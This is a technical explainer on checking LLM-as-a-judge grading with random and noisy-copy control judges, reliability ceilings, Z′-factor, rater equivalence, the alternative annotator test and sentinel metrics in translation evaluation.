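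It takes grades from at least two people to learn what score the statistic gives a judge that disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other. In *BLUEX v2*, the two reviewers disagreed on 5.5% of the items, so a noisy copy with the same disagreement rate would flip 5.5% of the grades. Each reviewer's own error rate can be lower than that. If both have the same error rate $e$ and make their errors independently, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the items, which makes $e$ about 2.8%.

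On longer scales, one can choose the noise to match the correlation $\rho$ between two people's grades. Solving the formula above gives $\sigma = s\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, or 1.2 times $s$ for a correlation of 0.64. So much noise makes the copy's grades far more spread out than any person's, and clipping then distorts them. It is better to pull each grade towards the mean first:

$$y = \bar{x} + \rho\,(x - \bar{x}) + e, \qquad \sigma_e = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

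Before rounding and clipping, this copy has the correlation $\rho$ with the human grades and the same standard deviation.

Sometimes people disagree so much that a matched copy is useless as a positive control. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) had 28 people each grade 40 Java assignments by beginners. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged only 0.2 for correctness and was below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. The study also included one assignment twice. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times.

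If two such graders' grades had a correlation of 0.2, a matched copy would also score 0.2 on average. But with 40 assignments, a random judge's correlation often falls between about −0.3 and 0.3. A developer could raise the positive control's score by adding less noise, but that wouldn't make these grades a good standard for evaluating a judge.

### The copy inherits human errors

The main objection to the noisy copy is that it gets credit for reproducing nearly all the mistakes in the human grades, so it would score higher than a judge that graded every answer correctly.

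Suppose a human grade is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. The reliability $R$ of the grades is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, $R = s_t^2/s^2$, where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of true quality. A judge that knew the true quality $t$ would have a covariance of $s_t^2$ with the human grades, and so a correlation of

$$\frac{s_t^2}{s_t\, s} = \frac{s_t}{s} = \sqrt{R}$$

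A second person's grades also have a covariance of $s_t^2$ with the first person's, but their standard deviation is $s$, so the correlation is $R$. If $R$ is 0.64, the judge that gives the true grades has a correlation of 0.80 with the first person's grades, and the second person has 0.64. A noisy copy with $\sigma = s/3$ scores 0.95, however unreliable the human grades are.

A real judge should not be expected to reach 0.95, as the objection says. On a large sample, a judge that agreed that closely with these grades would be suspicious, because it would have to predict the graders' random errors. It might have seen their grades in training. But the copy is meant to test the statistic and the code, so errors in the human grades don't matter. If a copy that should score 0.95 gets 0.60, those errors are not the cause.

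The target for a judge is the ceiling $\sqrt{R}$, and estimating it requires several grades per item. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a method for average ratings that works even if some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. For each item, one divides the variance of its ratings by their number, which estimates how much of the average is noise. Let $N$ be the mean of these values over all items and $V$ the variance of the average ratings. The ceiling is

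$$\sqrt{\frac{V - N}{V}}$$

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. To check the method, he split the ratings of four datasets into halves and calculated the ceiling from one half. The square of that ceiling should equal the correlation between the halves. When he split by rater, the two figures were both 0.80 for one set of speech recordings, both 0.73 for films and both 0.50 for music. For a second set of recordings, they were 0.26 and 0.30.

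He then applied it to a program that predicts how people rate sound quality. The program's predictions had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95, but only 0.39 for recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explain only part of the drop.

Averaging more people's grades raises the ceiling. If one person's grades have reliability $R$, the average of $k$ people's grades has reliability $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$, by the Spearman–Brown formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used ratings of how safe streets look in photographs, found a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating. The ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be close to the ceiling with one rating per photograph but far below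 it with twenty.

The ceiling is an estimate, and it can be very rough when the grades are unreliable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The correlation between halves of the raters was 0.049, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. The reported interval for that correlation is 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper warns that the figure depends on assumptions and isn't a universal limit. The ratings in *SCRIBE* were more reliable, at 0.72 to 0.84, which gives a ceiling of about 0.85 to 0.92. As a negative control for the ceiling, *SCRIBE* also shuffled the ratings across items, and reliability nearly always fell below 0.13.

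The highest correlation that a noiseless model could expect is $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the correlation between two panels of raters. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses $R$ itself as the ceiling. If $R$ were 0.64, the correct ceiling would be 0.8, and a model that scored 0.75 would wrongly appear to have exceeded it.

A judge whose own grades vary from run to run has a lower maximum expected correlation with the human grades. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this maximum as the square root of the human grades' reliability times the judge's. With reliabilities of 0.64 for the human grades and 0.81 for the judge, the maximum is 0.72. Another approach is to use the statistic PRMSE, which estimates how well the judge predicts the true scores rather than the observed human grades.

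### A held-out person as the positive control

An alternative to the noisy copy is to have another person grade the same items and score that person as if they were a judge. This positive control's grades contain real human errors and don't inherit the errors of the grades they are compared with. It costs as much as any other human grading, while the noisy copy is free.

If a judge has a correlation of $c$ with true quality, and its errors are independent of the graders', its correlation with the human grades is $c\sqrt{R}$. For a held-out person, $c$ is $\sqrt{R}$, so a judge scores higher than that person exactly when its correlation with true quality is higher than theirs. Han and colleagues found that some judges had a slightly higher kappa with people than people had with each other, up to 0.813 against 0.801. They suggest that such judges might be oversimplifying, but a judge with somewhat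 smaller random errors than a person would produce the same result.

A judge can agree with the human consensus better than a single rater does and still be far from the highest correlation possible. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners. A single rater had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus of all 80, but the consensus was so reliable that a perfect judge could have reached 0.99.

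Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human raters alongside machine translation metrics. They took one set of human grades as the standard and scored the other sets as if they were metrics. Several raters usually share the grading in these datasets, and the same rater can appear in two sets, which would inflate the agreement between the sets. Proietti and colleagues therefore kept only the part of each test set that separate groups of raters had graded.

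The metrics often tied with or beat the human graders. In a 2024 test of translations from English to Spanish, the held-out human graders scored 80.1% on ranking the translation systems, while the best metric scored 86.1%.

Proietti and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that metrics now grade as well as people. One is that a held-out person may be a poor grader. In a 2023 English–German test with only 145 source texts, three sets of human grades made with the same detailed procedure scored 58.4%, 57.7% and 46.7% on ranking translations of the same text. Another is that this statistic favors metrics with continuous scores over people, who give only a few distinct grades. Scoring a noisy copy of the human grades with and without rounding would show how much of the gap between metrics and people comes from the format of the grades.

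With several graders, each can take a turn as the held-out person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) correlates each rater with the average of the others, which gives a range of human scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, uses a formal version called the alt-test. For each human grader, the test checks whether the judge matches the remaining graders about as well as that person does. The judge passes if it does so for at least half of the human graders.

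### Human errors cluster on hard items

The recipes above spread errors evenly over the items, but people make more errors on some items than on others. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers to label 50,000 small photographs as one of ten things, such as a cat or a truck, with three workers per photograph. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. All three workers agreed on 60% of the photographs, and a majority vote was wrong on 9%. If every photograph had been equally hard, and the errors had spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, those figures would have been 56% and 6%.

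A majority vote therefore removes fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent. Shared errors also distort the ceiling. In a harder version with 100 categories, the most common label workers gave to streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong. Two people who make the same mistake agree with each other, so their mistake raises reliability as if it were true quality. A judge that gave the right answer would then score below $\sqrt{R}$.

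Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, measured how much items and people each contribute to labeling errors. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about 2.1 times the odds of an error, while a person one standard deviation worse than average had only 1.35 times the odds. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error, but that figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the labels. Errors can also vary with the type of item. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), people who labeled aerial images made more errors in some categories, and on some pictures, than others.

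Gu and colleagues compared three kinds of artificial noise with human errors on a set of photographs that had about 50 human labels each, after raising the share of human errors to match. Evenly spread errors were the least realistic, but not by much. On a measure where 0 means identical, their distance from the human labels was 0.207, compared with 0.196 for errors that depended on the category and 0.180 for labels from deliberately imperfect image classifiers, which tend to fail on hard photographs.

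Giving each item its own probability of an error makes no difference to a single noisy copy if those probabilities are unrelated to the items' grades or content, because each grade still has the same overall chance of changing. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) begins its recipe with this step, drawing each item's error rate from a bell curve with its ends cut off. The rates matter only if they depend on the items themselves or if several copies share them, as when several people struggle with the same items.

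Kappa can fall a lot if, for example, fails are harder to grade than passes. People passed 180 of the 200 answers. If we again flip 20 grades, but this time ten passes and ten fails, agreement is still 90% but kappa is 0.44 instead of 0.59. Kappa depends only on how many passes and fails change, not on which ones. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by just two rates, one for passes and one for fails, which carry the same information as its sensitivity and specificity. A copy with the same two rates as a real judge would have about the same kappa, even if the judge's errors were all on long answers and the copy's were scattered at random.

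A developer who has several human grades per item can put the copy's errors on the items where people disagreed, then calculate agreement separately for disputed and undisputed items. Some disputed items may have more than one valid grade, so a changed grade on those items isn't necessarily an error.

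## How to read the gap between the two controls

A developer who knows what the two controls should score can run them on a real sample and see where the real judges fall between them.

### The procedure

1. Choose the agreement statistic before looking at any judge's score, and decide how to treat ties, missing grades and undefined values.
2. Calculate what a random judge and a noisy copy should score on these human grades.
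3. Shuffle the human grades 1,000 times and put each shuffle through the code as if it were a judge. Record the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For percent agreement and mean absolute error, also score the best constant judge.
4. Do the same with 1,000 noisy copies, drawing new noise each time.
5. Compare both means with the calculated scores. If they differ, find the fault before going on.
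6. Score the real judges with the same code, and give each score a bootstrap interval.
7. Repeat step 4 at several noise levels and check that the scores fall steadily.

To make a bootstrap interval for a sample of 200 items, a computer randomly draws 200 items from it, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

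In the running example, people passed 70% of 200 answers, and the judge had a kappa of 0.625, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.74. Shuffles mostly score between −0.14 and 0.14. Copies of the human grades with 10% flipped average 0.77 and mostly score between 0.68 and 0.86. The judge clearly agrees with the human grades more than a shuffle does, and probably somewhat less than such a copy does.

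Step 7 gives a finer scale:

| Grades flipped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected kappa | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0 |

The judge's kappa of 0.625 is about what a copy of the human grades would score with 17% of them flipped. The judge disagreed with people on only 15% of the answers, but a disproportionate share of its errors were on answers that people had graded as failing, which lowers kappa more.

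Some statistics don't fall as the noise rises. Suppose people pass half the answers, and a developer validates judges by comparing their pass rates with the human pass rate. Copies of the human grades with 10% or 40% flipped also pass about half, and so does a judge that grades at random. All of them look excellent by this measure, because a pass rate doesn't depend on which answers passed.

### The rescaled score

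The position of a judge between the controls can be written as one number:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{judge} - \text{random judge}}{\text{noisy copy} - \text{random judge}}$$

Each control's score is its mean over many runs. A judge that scores the same as the random control gets 0, and one that scores the same as the noisy copy gets 1. The judge in the example gets 0.625/0.77 = 0.81. The formula also works for mean absolute error, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

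Kappa is percent agreement already rescaled between two controls. The lower control is a shuffle of the judge's own grades, and the upper control is an exact copy of the human grades.

A rescaled score means little unless you know how the noisy copy was made. With 5% of the grades flipped instead of 10%, the same judge scores 0.71. A score above 1 is valid because a real judge can make fewer errors than the copy.

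Rescaling also doesn't make different statistics interchangeable. The judge that grades one point too low on the five-point scale has a correlation of 0.97, and a copy with 20% of its grades moved by one level has 0.92, so the judge's rescaled score is 1.05. On mean absolute error, the judge has 0.90, the copy 0.20 and a shuffle 1.20, so the judge's rescaled score is only 0.30. The developer still has to decide whether constant harshness matters.

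### The Z′-factor

The rescaled score uses only the means of the controls. If their scores vary so much from run to run that they overlap, a judge's place between them is mostly luck. Drug researchers have the same problem when they test thousands of compounds in one assay. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced a measure for it that is now standard:

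$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_n)}{|\mu_p - \mu_n|}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive control's scores, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the same for the negative control. The formula gives the fraction of the distance between the two means that is left after removing a band three standard deviations wide from each end. The result is 1 if neither control's scores vary and negative if the bands overlap.

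Take kappa on 200 items, half of them human passes, with each grade in the copy flipped with a probability of 10%. The copy's mean is 0.80 and the random judge's is 0. With balanced grades, kappa is twice the percent agreement minus 1, so its standard deviation is twice that of a proportion:

$$\sigma_n = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.071, \qquad \sigma_p = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} = 0.042$$

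This gives $Z'$ = 1 − 3(0.071 + 0.042)/0.80 = 0.58. With 50 items, both standard deviations double and $Z'$ is 0.15. For these settings the formula simplifies to $1 - 6/\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 0 at 36 items and 0.5 at 144. You need more items when the grades are lopsided. If people pass 90% of the answers, $Z'$ is about 0.30 with 200 items and below zero with 50.

The copy's grades should be flipped independently here, each with a 10% chance. Flipping exactly 10% of them is better for a single copy, but on balanced grades it always gives a kappa of exactly 0.80. $Z'$ would then rise to 0.73, because the calculation would leave out how much the kappa of a judge with a 10% chance of error varies from sample to sample.

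Recommended minimums for $Z'$ vary. ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, calls 0.5 the absolute minimum and anything above 0.9 excellent. *Genome-wide RNAi screen for genes regulating glycolytic response to vemurafenib* accepts any value above 0.1 for its type of screen, and warns that $Z'$ works poorly when the positive control is only moderately strong.

In *Z' Does Not Need to Be > 0.5*, Bar and Zweifach (2020) argue against a fixed cutoff for $Z'$. They found that four chapters of an authoritative assay manual require a $Z'$ of 0.5 without giving a reason. They simulated a screen of 40,000 compounds, of which about 100 truly inhibited their target by at least half, and set the threshold for a hit so that 80% of the hits would be genuine. An assay with a $Z'$ of 0.9 found 99% of these strong inhibitors, one with 0.5 found 84%, and one with 0.1 still found 58%.

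They also describe how trying to meet the cutoff can make an assay worse. To get above 0.5 in one of their own screens, they used a very high dose of the activating substance, which they suspect hid the weaker competitors they were looking for. A developer validating judges can easily make the same mistake. On 50 balanced items, flipping 1% of the copy's grades instead of 10% raises $Z'$ from 0.15 to 0.48, although the sample is no better at evaluating real judges. Before calculating $Z'$, the developer should choose a noise level close to the error rate they would accept in a real judge.

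### Telling similar judges apart

The sample of 200 balanced items has a $Z'$ of 0.58, which meets the usual laboratory standard. Yet it can't reliably tell a judge with a 10% error rate from one with 12%. Their expected kappas are 0.80 and 0.76, and they should make 20 and 24 errors. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 + 200 \times 0.12 \times 0.88} = 6.3$$

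This is larger than the expected difference of 4, and the worse judge makes fewer errors than the better one about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level would require about 3,800 items.

Real judges tend to fail on the same hard items, so a paired comparison can measure the difference between them more precisely. Suppose both judges are wrong on the same 18 answers, the better one is also wrong on 2 others, and the worse one on 6 others. The 18 shared errors cancel out, so only 8 answers affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference in error rates falls from 3.1 percentage points to 1.4, and the number of items needed falls to about 780.

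A bootstrap of the difference should score both judges on the same random draw of items each time and record the difference between their scores. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap loses the benefit of this pairing. Even the paired comparison can't establish whether the difference is real with 200 items, because a fair coin would split 8 answers at least as unevenly as 2 to 6 about 29% of the time.

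Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found the same weakness in language models that judge whether a passage answers a search query. For 43 queries, they used human grades to put the retrieved passages in the best possible order. They then made five worse rankings by swapping some top passages with bottom ones. According to the human grades, all six rankings differed significantly from one another.

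The smallest judge, Gemini v1 Nano, had a kappa of about 0 with people and gave the six rankings almost the same score. A much larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored the best ranking at 0.864 and the two worst at 0.783 and 0.771. But it put 3 of the 15 pairs of rankings in the wrong order, all with scores under the human grades that differed by less than 0.03. Comparing only the best and worst rankings would have made this judge look reliable.

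### Discriminative power

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, call this ability to separate competitors discriminative power. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, used it to compare ways of scoring search engines, measuring it as the share of pairs of engines for which a significance test finds a difference. In judge validation, judges take the place of the engines and graded items take the place of the queries. If 30 of the 45 pairs that ten judges form differ significantly on one agreement statistic, and only 18 do on another, the first statistic has more discriminative power on that sample.

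Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, also used the same tests to estimate how large a difference must be to reach a given confidence level. Such an estimate can help a developer decide whether a gain of 0.03 in kappa is worth attention.

Testing each pair separately produces false alarms. With ten equally good judges and a 5% threshold, about two of the 45 pairs would look different. NTCIR, a Japanese project that organises evaluations of search technology, recommends software that tests all pairs together.

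A statistic can have high discriminative power without measuring the right thing. For example, the average length of a judge's explanations would reliably separate most judges. Noisy copies help because the experimenter knows which of two copies has more errors, and can count only the significant differences that favor the copy with fewer.

McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) show in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* that a count of significant pairs can hide errors. They compared search engines using human relevance grades and again using grades from another source, and treated the human results as correct. In one case, the other grades produced ten false differences and missed ten real ones, so both sets of grades gave the same number of significant pairs.

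On data from 2019, grades from the language model Llama 3 put the engines in much the same order as human grades did (Kendall's correlation 0.845), but missed 85 of the 173 significant differences. McKechnie and colleagues suggest reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the share of significant differences found and the share of other pairs correctly identified as not significantly different. Chance gives 0.5, and Llama 3 scored 0.750.

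They also tried a crude method that marks the most frequently retrieved passages as relevant without using their text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.495 on the 2019 data but 0.726 on the 2020 data, where Llama 3 had 0.727. Llama 3 was well ahead on Kendall's correlation in 2020, with 0.855 against 0.528. A reader who saw only the model's 0.727 would not know that a method that ignores the text scored almost the same.

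### Outcomes and likely causes

When a control gets a surprising score, the calculation from step 2 helps find the cause. If the score matches the calculation, the problem is probably in the statistic or the sample rather than the code. If it doesn't match, the problem is probably in the code or the files.

| Outcome | Likely cause if the score matches the calculation | Likely cause if it doesn't |
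|---|---|---|
| Random judge scores high | Lopsided base rates, with a statistic that doesn't correct for chance | Human grades leaked into the judge's column |
| Noisy copy scores low | Narrow range of grades, or a statistic that handles ties badly | Misaligned items (score near zero) or a reversed scale (negative score) |
| Noisy copy scores 1.00 | Too little noise, or rounding removed it | The code compares the human grades with themselves |
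| The two controls overlap | Too few items, or too much noise in the copy | Misaligned items |
| Score doesn't fall as noise rises | The statistic ignores errors on individual items | The code reuses the first copy |

Partial misalignment is harder to spot than a complete failure. Suppose one file lacks row 121, so the last 80 of 200 grades are paired with the wrong answers. A noisy copy that should have a kappa of 0.77 would get about 0.46. A real judge with that score would look mediocre, and people might not suspect the file. Scoring the first and second halves of the sample separately would reveal the problem.

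If both controls score as calculated and the real judge scores badly, the judge itself may be poor. But the developer should also check the step that turns the judge's text into grades, because the controls skip it. A program that searches for the word "pass" would record "does not pass" as a pass.

### Counting how many raters a judge is worth

Making a noisy copy requires an arbitrary choice of noise level. If each item has several human grades, a developer can instead compare the judge with groups of people of different sizes. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) define a judge's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined grades score as well as the judge's.

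To find a judge's rater equivalence, researchers set one person's grades aside as the standard. They then combine the grades of one other person, then two, then three, and score each combination against the standard. Repeating this with different people and averaging the results gives a curve of score against group size. The rater equivalence is the group size at which the curve reaches the judge's score. It can be fractional. For example, 1.96 means a group with two people on 96% of the items and one on the rest. The curve starts at the score of an uninformed judge because, with no grades to use, the only possible prediction is the base rate.

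For correlations, one can work out the curve from the reliability $R$ of a single person's grades. If the group's grade is an average and everyone's errors are independent, the correlation between $k$ people and one more person is

$$r_k = \sqrt{R \cdot \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}}$$

With $R$ = 0.64, the curve rises from 0.64 for one person towards a ceiling of 0.80. A judge that scores 0.70 is worth just under two people, one that scores 0.75 about four, and one that scores 0.78 about eleven. Near the ceiling, a tiny change in the score greatly changes the number of people, so the estimate needs a wide interval.

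Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three published datasets. A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was as informative as 4.24 people, and as informative as 7.63 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A program that rated the credibility of news events was as informative as 0.48 people, or roughly one person rating half of the events. For pairs of images on Reddit, the difference in net votes predicted which image people would prefer about as well as 2.39 people, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

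The last figure depends on combining the human votes well. A cruder method, which treats the share of votes as a probability, raised the figure from 2.39 to 11.41. After a single vote, that method gives one result a probability of 100%, and the scoring rule heavily penalises this overconfidence. The group of people is then a weak positive control, so the judge looks better than it is.

The judge and the group must also be scored against the same standard. Comparing a judge's correlation with the average of all raters to one person's correlation with another is misleading, because the average is less noisy and so easier to match. For subjective questions, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one person at a time. If 60% of people would pass each answer, a judge that passes everything agrees with a random person 60% of the time but almost always agrees with the majority of a large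 panel.

### The alternative annotator test

Rater equivalence is a number, while the alternative annotator test (alt-test), which *BenGER* used, gives a yes-or-no result on whether a judge can replace a human grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it to use grades from at least three people on the same 50 to 100 items.

For each left-out person, let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if a significance test, corrected for the number of people, supports

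$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the human graders.

The experiments covered six language models, including GPT-4o, and ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Whether a model passes therefore depends on $\varepsilon$ much as a rescaled score depends on the noise level.

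Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging $\rho^f$ over the people, and they call the result the advantage probability. It too needs a lower reference point, although they describe it as easy to interpret. Suppose three people grade answers pass or fail, half the answers deserve to pass, and each person is independently right 90% of the time. A judge that flips a coin would have an advantage probability of about 0.64, mainly because it ties with the left-out person whenever they give the same grade. It would still fail the test itself, since $\rho^h$ would be about 0.96.

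Even a judge that always gives the same grade can pass. On one dataset of summaries, Mistral-v3 had the highest advantage probability of the six models, although its grades had a correlation of only 0.12 with human grades. This came from consistency, one of the four qualities graded. Experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral-v3 also gave mostly 5s. Its advantage probability on that quality was 0.87, compared with around 0.45 for the other models.

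A judge that always gave a 5 would score at least 0.89, because it ties whenever the left-out expert gives a 5. The expert could beat it on at most the other 11% of summaries, which is below the allowance of 0.2. With enough items, this judge would pass the test if each expert gave 5s about equally often. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare grades more weight when the grades are this lopsided. Running a constant judge through the test would show whether that weighting is necessary.

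The test also needs enough items per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts (2026)*, 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which made the pass-or-fail result uninformative, so the study relied on the advantage probability. *AltRA-Test (2026)* repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the mixed group agrees less than the people alone, which avoids testing people one by one.

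## Uninformed judges in published benchmarks

Several published evaluations include an uninformed judge alongside the real ones. In most of them, a coin flip is the easiest uninformed judge to beat. Judges that always give the same answer, judges that see only part of the item, and the highest-scoring of many random judges can all do better.

### Metrics that see only part of a translation

The organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, collect human grades for many systems' translations and rank metrics by how well they agree with those grades. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this ranking with "sentinel metrics", which could not grade translations properly. One is given only the source text, one only the candidate (the translation to be graded) and one only the reference (a human translation).

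According to *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the sentinels are models trained on human grades from WMT's 2017–2022 competitions. Some grades came from direct assessment, in which people give each translation an overall rating, and others from MQM, in which experts mark each error and its severity. Unlike a random judge, a sentinel can therefore learn the same shortcuts as a serious metric.

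The source-only sentinel has no way to tell a good translation of a sentence from a bad one, but it can learn which sentences are hard to translate. Suppose three systems translate an easy text and a hard one, and people subtract points for errors:

| | System A | System B | System C | Source-only metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 for all three |
| Hard text | −8 | −9 | −10 | −9 for all three |

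System A is always best and system C always worst, and the metric misses this completely. Its score depends on how one groups the translations:

- With no grouping, one correlation covers all six translations. It is 0.98.
- Grouping by system means calculating a correlation across texts for each system, then averaging. The result is 1.00.
- Grouping by segment means calculating a correlation across systems for each text, then averaging. The metric's scores don't vary within a text, so the correlation is undefined, and WMT counts it as 0.

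Only grouping by segment tests whether a metric can pick the better of two translations of the same text. On WMT's 2023 data, Perrella and colleagues found that sentinels ranked above some genuine metrics under the other two groupings.

An ordinary random judge would not have revealed this, because its expected correlation is 0 under all three groupings. A developer can get a similar warning without training anything by shuffling human grades only among translations of the same text, much as Lei and colleagues shuffled scores within groups of questions. In the example, the shuffled grades have an expected ungrouped correlation of 0.96 with the originals.

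The organisers included all three sentinels in the 2024 competition. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* compares that year's metrics on four agreement statistics. On two of them, the source-only and reference-only sentinels both score 0 and rank 25th, as they should when a statistic compares only translations of the same text. On the third, they score 0.262 and 0.246 and rank 13th and 15th, so that statistic must reward differences between texts. On the fourth, both score 0.429 and rank 25th, for a reason related to ties.

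The candidate-only sentinel does much better, ranking 11th, 10th, 6th and 16th on the four statistics. It isn't entirely uninformed, because clumsy grammar is visible without the source and people subtract points for it. The sentinel may also recognise the style of a strong translation system. But it can't detect that a fluent translation means the opposite of the source, so it ought to rank well below metrics that can compare the two texts. Its rank of 6th means that either the third statistic gives little credit for comparing the texts or many of the metrics hardly compare them. Perrella and colleagues also suspected the metrics, and warned that even the best might rely on spurious correlations in their training data.

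In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and colleagues released improved versions of the source-only sentinel for a new purpose, searching large collections for texts that translation systems are likely to translate badly.

### Ties and the constant metric

People often give two translations of the same text equal grades, especially when both are free of errors. Kendall's correlation gives no credit for predicting such a tie. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a pairwise accuracy that does. For each pair of translations, the metric predicts that one is better, that the other is better, or that they tie:

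$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A metric that gives every translation of a text the same score predicts only ties, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people rated as ties. The source-only and reference-only sentinels both score this way, which explains why their accuracies are identical. People presumably rated 42.9% of the pairs as ties.

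Most trained metrics almost never predict a tie, because they return scores with many decimals. If people rate 42.9% of the pairs as ties, a metric that never predicts a tie can't exceed 57.1% accuracy. If it orders three quarters of the remaining pairs correctly, it gets 42.8%, no better than the constant metric.

*Ties Matter* solves this with tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and picks the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. A large enough threshold makes every pair a tie, which turns any metric into the constant metric. A metric calibrated on the test data therefore can't score below the constant metric's 0.429. The candidate-only sentinel's 0.517 is only 15% of the way from that minimum to a perfect score.

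The minimum score for a calibrated metric also rises as translation systems improve, because more pairs are error-free and tied. If people tied 70% of the pairs, every calibrated metric would score at least 0.70, and a reader comparing results across years could mistake the higher scores for progress in metrics.

Perrella and colleagues found that calibration also favours metrics with continuous scores. A metric that gives whole grades from 0 to 5 has only a few possible thresholds. One may tie 30% of the pairs and the next 65%, with nothing near 43%. Choosing the threshold on separate data removes part of the advantage, because a continuous metric's threshold can then no longer be fitted to the test pairs.

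*Ties Matter* recommends reporting precision and recall separately for ties and for correctly ordered pairs, to show what produces a metric's accuracy. The constant metric would have 100% recall for human ties and 0% for correctly ordered pairs, which would make it clear that the metric can't tell better outputs from worse ones.

A noisy copy of the human grades would be a useful check here. A little unrounded noise breaks every human tie, so the copy can't score above 57.1% before calibration. After calibration, it should score close to 100%. If it doesn't, the calibration code has a fault.

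### The random judge in JudgeEval

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents to replicate machine learning papers from scratch. A rubric for each paper breaks the work into pass/fail requirements, often hundreds of them, and a language model grades each one. To validate this judge, the researchers built a test called JudgeEval from partial replications of five papers, which they graded by hand. They ran a random judge alongside the models:

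| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Share of the distance from random F1 to 1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.20 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.47 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | $66 |

GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 0.59 is more than half of the maximum, but only a fifth of the way from the random judge's score to that maximum. The stronger models are clearly informed judges. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because it nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the cost.

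A judge that passes everything might have been a harder baseline to beat than the random one. The paper's statistics are averaged across papers, but it doesn't make clear whether the F1 for passes is also averaged with the F1 for fails. If the two aren't averaged, the random judge's precision of 0.49 implies that about half of the requirements were met, and passing everything would give an F1 of up to 0.66, above GPT-4o-mini's score. If they are averaged, passing everything would give only about 0.33. Adding this judge to the table would have shown whether it was harder to beat, at no cost.

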